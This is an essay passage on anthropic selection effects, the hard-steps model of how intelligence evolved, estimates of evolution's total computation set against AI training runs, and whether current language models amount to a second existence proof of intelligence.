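Philosophers disagree about how to correct for the selection effect, and most use one of two rules. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if someone had picked you at random from all the observers in some group, called the reference class. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers, in proportion to their number.

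Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under self-sampling, heads is now 100 times as likely as tails, because everyone would be in those rooms after heads but only 1% of people after tails. Under self-indication, tails was 100 times as likely before you saw the room number, so heads and tails are now equally likely.

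### One in ten or one in a billion

Suppose a trillion planets in the universe have life. On the Easy hypothesis, intelligence evolves on one in ten of them, which gives 100 billion civilisations. On the Hard hypothesis, it evolves on one in a billion, which gives about 1,000. We assume that all civilisations are the same size and that the two hypotheses are equally likely before we consider our own existence.

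| Way of reasoning | Odds of Easy against Hard, given that we evolved |
|---|---|
| Treat the Earth as a planet picked at random | 0.1 to 0.000000001, or 100 million to 1 |
| Self-sampling among evolved civilisations | 1 to 1 |
| Self-indication | 100 billion to 1,000, or 100 million to 1 |

The first row ignores the selection effect. In the second, every member of the group finds that intelligence evolved on its planet, whichever hypothesis is true, so the observation doesn't help decide between them. Self-indication gives the same large number as the first row, but because the Easy universe has 100 million times as many observers.

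Self-indication can outweigh strong contrary evidence. If biologists had good reasons to think the Hard hypothesis a million times as likely as the Easy one, someone who used this rule would still favour Easy by 100 to 1. Many philosophers consider this problem, called the Presumptuous Philosopher, a reason to reject the rule. Shulman and Bostrom add that anyone who uses the rule and gives any chance at all to a universe with infinitely many observers like us would have to be certain of it.

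Under the self-indication rule, we also count only observers whose evidence matches ours. We appeared late in our planet's life and have found no sign of other civilisations. Few civilisations would be in that position if intelligence evolved very quickly and easily. The rule therefore favours the view that intelligence is moderately hard to evolve, or that some obstacle stops civilisations from spreading after they appear. It is still very unlikely under this rule that intelligence is extremely hard to evolve.

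The even odds from self-sampling depend on choices that are hard to justify. If the universe had only a million planets with life, the chance that anyone existed at all would be just 1 in 1,000 on the Hard hypothesis, so our existence would favour Easy by about 1,000 to 1. The choice of reference class matters even more. If it included all animals, being a person rather than a beetle would be about 100 million times as likely on the Easy hypothesis, because people or their equivalents would make up a correspondingly larger share of the animal population.

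In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) propose another rule to avoid such problems. They multiply the probability that someone with exactly your memories exists by the probability of picking that person from the whole population. More civilisations would raise the first probability and lower the second. If the population consists of evolved civilisations, the two changes cancel and the odds stay even. Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice of population makes no real difference as long as it is large enough for the question, but they leave the formal theory to later work. Evolved civilisations may not be a large enough population for asking how often intelligence evolves.

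Without agreement on these rules, our own evolution cannot show by itself that intelligence evolves easily. Better evidence has to come from facts that observers would not necessarily find.

### Crows and octopuses

The selection effect guarantees that our ancestors became intelligent, but it doesn't apply to other branches of the family tree. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses still evolved large nervous systems and good memories, and they use tools. Crows and ravens also became intelligent, after evolving separately from us for about 300 million years, as did elephants, after about 100 million.

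If evolving from that worm into an animal that uses tools had taken a one-in-a-million stroke of luck, people would still find the lucky step in their own ancestry, but they should not expect to find it again in octopuses and crows. These animals are therefore good evidence, even under self-sampling, that evolving from the worm to tool use was fairly easy.

How far these animals get towards human intelligence is less certain. Shulman and Bostrom mention Betty, a crow that, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. In 2016 Christian Rutz and colleagues reported that wild crows of the same species also bend twigs when making tools, so Betty may have been less inventive than she seemed. Animals can also reach similar results by methods that don't lead any further, just as a chess program can beat any person without being a step towards conversation.

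All these animals also inherited something from the worm, and that inheritance could have been the lucky part. Eyes evolved in many separate lines of animals, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. Neurons might be a similar case. In a set of slides, Shulman lists the possibilities that remain if animals like these evolved their intelligence easily: human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve, the step from crow or chimpanzee to human may be hard, or the worm may have had an exceptionally good nervous system to build on.

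The first species to reach human-level intelligence may prevent others from reaching it, so our being the only living species with it doesn't show that the final step was hard. Mills, Macalady and colleagues suggest in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025) that human-level intelligence may have evolved more than once among our relatives, and that our species then drove the others to extinction. Researchers still debate whether this happened to the Neanderthals.

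### The dispute over hard steps

The timing of our evolution provides another clue. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noted that the time intelligent life took to appear on Earth is within a factor of about two of the time the Earth stays habitable. He saw no reason for the pace of evolution to match the lifetime of the Sun, so he thought that intelligence typically takes either much less time to evolve or much more. If it took much less, we should have appeared long ago. Carter therefore concluded that it usually takes far longer than a planet stays habitable, and that the Earth is a rare exception.

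In his model, evolution has to pass through some number n of hard steps in order. A hard step is one that would take longer, on average, than the planet stays habitable. The chance of completing all n steps by time t is then proportional to tⁿ. On the few planets where they all happen, they fall like n points scattered at random over the habitable period, T, and divide it into n + 1 gaps of equal average length. The last step therefore happens, on average, at

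nT/(n + 1).

This formula does not include the difficulty of the individual steps. The economist Robin Hanson explained why with the example of someone who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. If we hear only about the people who succeed, a lock that normally takes ten hours and one that normally takes a million years will have taken them about the same time, because anyone who was slow at either is missing from the sample.

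Carter assumed that the Earth would be habitable for 10 billion years. We appeared after 4.5 billion, close to the halfway point, which fits a single hard step. Later studies predict that the brightening Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable for complex life much sooner. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, puts the total at about 5.7 billion years. 80% of that has passed, which fits four steps. He then allows for long delays after some steps, such as the time oxygen took to build up in the air after bacteria began producing it. With 1.5 billion years of such delays, the best fit is two or three steps, including the emergence of humans.

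The timing is good evidence against a large number of hard steps. According to Shulman and Bostrom, with seven hard steps and 1.1 billion habitable years left on Earth, 21% of planets that evolved intelligence would have done so as early as ours. With 50 steps, the same formula gives about one planet in 50,000. But we can't tell from the timing how hard any one step was. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) argues that complex life on Earth may have longer left than earlier studies suggested, which would mean fewer hard steps. It also notes that even one hard step could make intelligence extremely rare.

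*The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) estimates how hard it is for intelligent life to evolve from the dates of four transitions: the origins of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence. The analysis starts without assuming even a rough size for the average waiting times, and finds that they probably exceed the Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. This result depends heavily on the starting assumption. Once a waiting time is much longer than the Earth's lifetime, making it longer still hardly changes how well it fits the dates, so the estimate partly depends on the longest waiting time the researchers were willing to consider.

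Mills and colleagues question whether there were any hard steps. They suggest that complex cells, animals and people each appeared fairly soon after the environment allowed it, for example when there was enough oxygen. Steps that seem to have happened only once may also have happened several times without leaving a trace. The ancestors of plants took in a photosynthetic bacterium more than a billion years ago, and an amoeba called *Paulinella* did much the same with a different bacterium about 100 million years ago. Biologists had long regarded the first event as unique. They know of only three species of these photosynthetic amoebae, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If the amoebae had died out a billion years ago, nobody would know about them.

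Hanson answered in *Life Without Hard Steps?* (2025). He accepted that any one of the transitions might have been delayed until the environment changed, but thought this didn't explain why they are roughly evenly spaced, or why the gaps between them are about as long as the time that remains. The hard-steps model predicts both. He also asked why the universe looks empty if none of the steps leading to us was difficult. These are fair objections, although five candidate steps with uncertain dates are weak evidence of a pattern, and people have searched only a small part of the sky for other civilisations.

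Astronomers may be able to settle part of the dispute. If oxygen-producing photosynthesis was a hard step, as Watson thinks, they should find almost no planets with oxygen-rich air. If Mills and colleagues are right, oxygen-rich air should be common on old planets like the Earth. Oxygen can build up without life, so Watson recommends also looking for methane in the same atmosphere.

Most of this matters less to engineers than to astronomers. If the improbable step was photosynthesis or the complex cell, intelligent life may be very rare, but engineers need neither because they can run computers on mains electricity. A hard step in the evolution of the brain would concern them more. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that at most one hard step is likely to have occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. That limits the number of obstacles Yudkowsky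 could have overlooked between ape and human, but a single very hard one would still undermine his argument.

Language could plausibly be that step. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues mention that it may have required a rare combination of genes, none of which was useful alone. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) treats symbolic language and the genetic code as two possible bottlenecks.

### How much computation evolution used

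Whether the plan to repeat evolution on computers is practical depends on how much computation it would take. In a 2020 draft report on AI timelines, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, used three main assumptions to estimate how much computation all the nervous systems in our evolutionary past had carried out.

- The relevant period began with the first neurons, about a billion years ago, or 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds.
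- About 10²¹ animals with neurons were alive at any time.
- The average animal had a brain like a nematode worm's, equivalent to about 10⁴ arithmetic operations per second.

Multiplying these gives about 3 × 10⁴¹ operations, and Cotra used a central figure of about 10⁴¹. She treated this as a rough upper limit on what engineers would need.

Shulman and Bostrom had counted neurons instead, and assumed 10²⁵ of them over the same period. They calculated that a computer would need between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second to simulate them in one year. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much detail a simulated neuron needs. The lower end seems too low. The simplest neuron they describe needs about one operation per second, which makes 10³⁴ operations per second for the whole simulation. Over a year, that is 3 × 10⁴¹ operations, almost the same as Cotra's figure.

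For comparison, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, estimated in 2025 that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train its Grok 4 model. That was among the largest published estimates at the time, and developers have probably used more since without saying how much.

| | Total operations |
|---|---|
| A human brain in its first 30 years, at 10¹⁵ per second | about 10²⁴ |
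| Training Grok 4, Epoch AI's estimate | about 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Evolution since the first neurons, Cotra's estimate | about 10⁴¹ |
| Evolution, Shulman and Bostrom's published range | 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ |

By Cotra's estimate, evolution used about 200 trillion times as much computation as training Grok 4 did. If the largest training runs grew 4.5-fold every year, roughly as they did in the early 2020s, they would catch up in about 22 years, but probably no one could pay for that much growth.

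The comparison omits the computation needed to simulate the animals' bodies and surroundings. It also assumes that one planet's worth of evolution is enough. On the Hard hypothesis, engineers would have to repeat the whole process about a billion times to expect one success, which would take 10⁵⁰ operations. But evolution was not directed at intelligence. Much of its selection was for other traits, such as resistance to parasites, and the same lethal mutations kept recurring. Engineers could avoid most of this waste. Shulman and Bostrom say nobody knows whether that would reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Closing the gap with Grok 4 would take a reduction of about 14 orders of magnitude.

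Yudkowsky objected in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that estimates of evolution's total computation are of little use, because engineers use computation in a completely different way. Events since then largely support him, as developers produced today's language models by gradient descent, without repeating evolution. Cotra's figure remains a reasonable guess at how much computation it would take to repeat evolution, which nobody has done.

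### Is present AI a second instance?

People would exist in 2026 whether or not engineers had succeeded in building AI, so the selection effect does not weaken the evidence from machines the way it weakens the evidence from evolution. If present AI systems are intelligent, they are in this respect a better existence proof than humans are.

The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that current language models already have human-level general intelligence. They pointed out that we call people intelligent without expecting them to be perfect, to master every subject or to work in any particular way inside, and said we should judge machines by the same standard. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, sets a higher standard, comparing models with a well-educated adult in ten areas of ability. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57% overall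 and 0% for storing new long-term memories. Newer models would do better overall, but developers still usually fix a model's weights after training, whereas people keep learning all their lives.

Critics have also looked for simple problems that models cannot solve. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a paper from Apple, reported that models that reason in writing failed completely on puzzles above a certain size. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 discs need 32,767. Alex Lawsen replied that the models had often run out of room to write the answer, and that some of the other puzzles had no solution. Most people would also make a mistake somewhere in a list of 32,767 moves, and nobody would conclude that they cannot reason.

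A better test is whether a system can cope with something new. The ARC Prize Foundation released such a test, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. Its small games come without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*, the best model at release scored 0.5%. Six months later, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software around the model and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's working information.

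The higher score is the relevant one for an existence proof, because the model and the software together are still a machine that engineers built, and this machine can work out unfamiliar games. The lower score is more useful for comparing models, since it shows what each can do with the same help. Neither score shows that the system could learn a trade or run a household, and the foundation says it is not claiming that GPT-6 Astra has general intelligence. But someone who argued in March that language models could not do this kind of learning would have to give up the argument or explain why these games no longer count.

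Much of the disagreement is therefore about what intelligence means. A single working aeroplane was enough to prove that machines can fly because everyone agreed on what flying was. If intelligence means solving a wide range of unfamiliar problems, present systems qualify. If it means being able to learn anything a person can, they have not yet been shown to qualify, and a long list of successes would not make up for one important gap.

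Models also depend heavily on human text. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton argued that systems which learn mainly from human data cannot go far beyond what people already know, and that future systems will need to learn from their own experience. Developers already use reinforcement learning on language models, but they start from models trained on human writing.

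Children learn from other people too, so this dependence does not stop the models from being intelligent, but it limits what they prove about the difficulty of the problem. If a craftsman in a country without clocks copies an imported one in wood, the copy proves that wooden clocks are possible and that he can make one, but it is little evidence of how long his country would have needed to invent the clock. Language models similarly prove that ordinary computer chips can support abilities that only brains had before, and that engineers can produce them with roughly 10²⁶ operations and trillions of words of text. They do not prove that engineers could have done it without the text.

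Some systems have learned without human examples. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go just by playing against itself, and it beat the strongest programs of the time. But people had given it the rules, which determine exactly who has won. Nobody has produced a closer equivalent for general intelligence, which would be a group of artificial agents that developed language and mathematics by themselves without ever seeing human writing.

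If language was the hard step in human evolution, engineers may have been able to skip it by training models on text that people had already written. The existing models are proof that this method works, whether or not intelligence is rare in the universe. An engineer who plans to do without human text still has only one example to rely on, the evolution of human intelligence, which took about four billion years.
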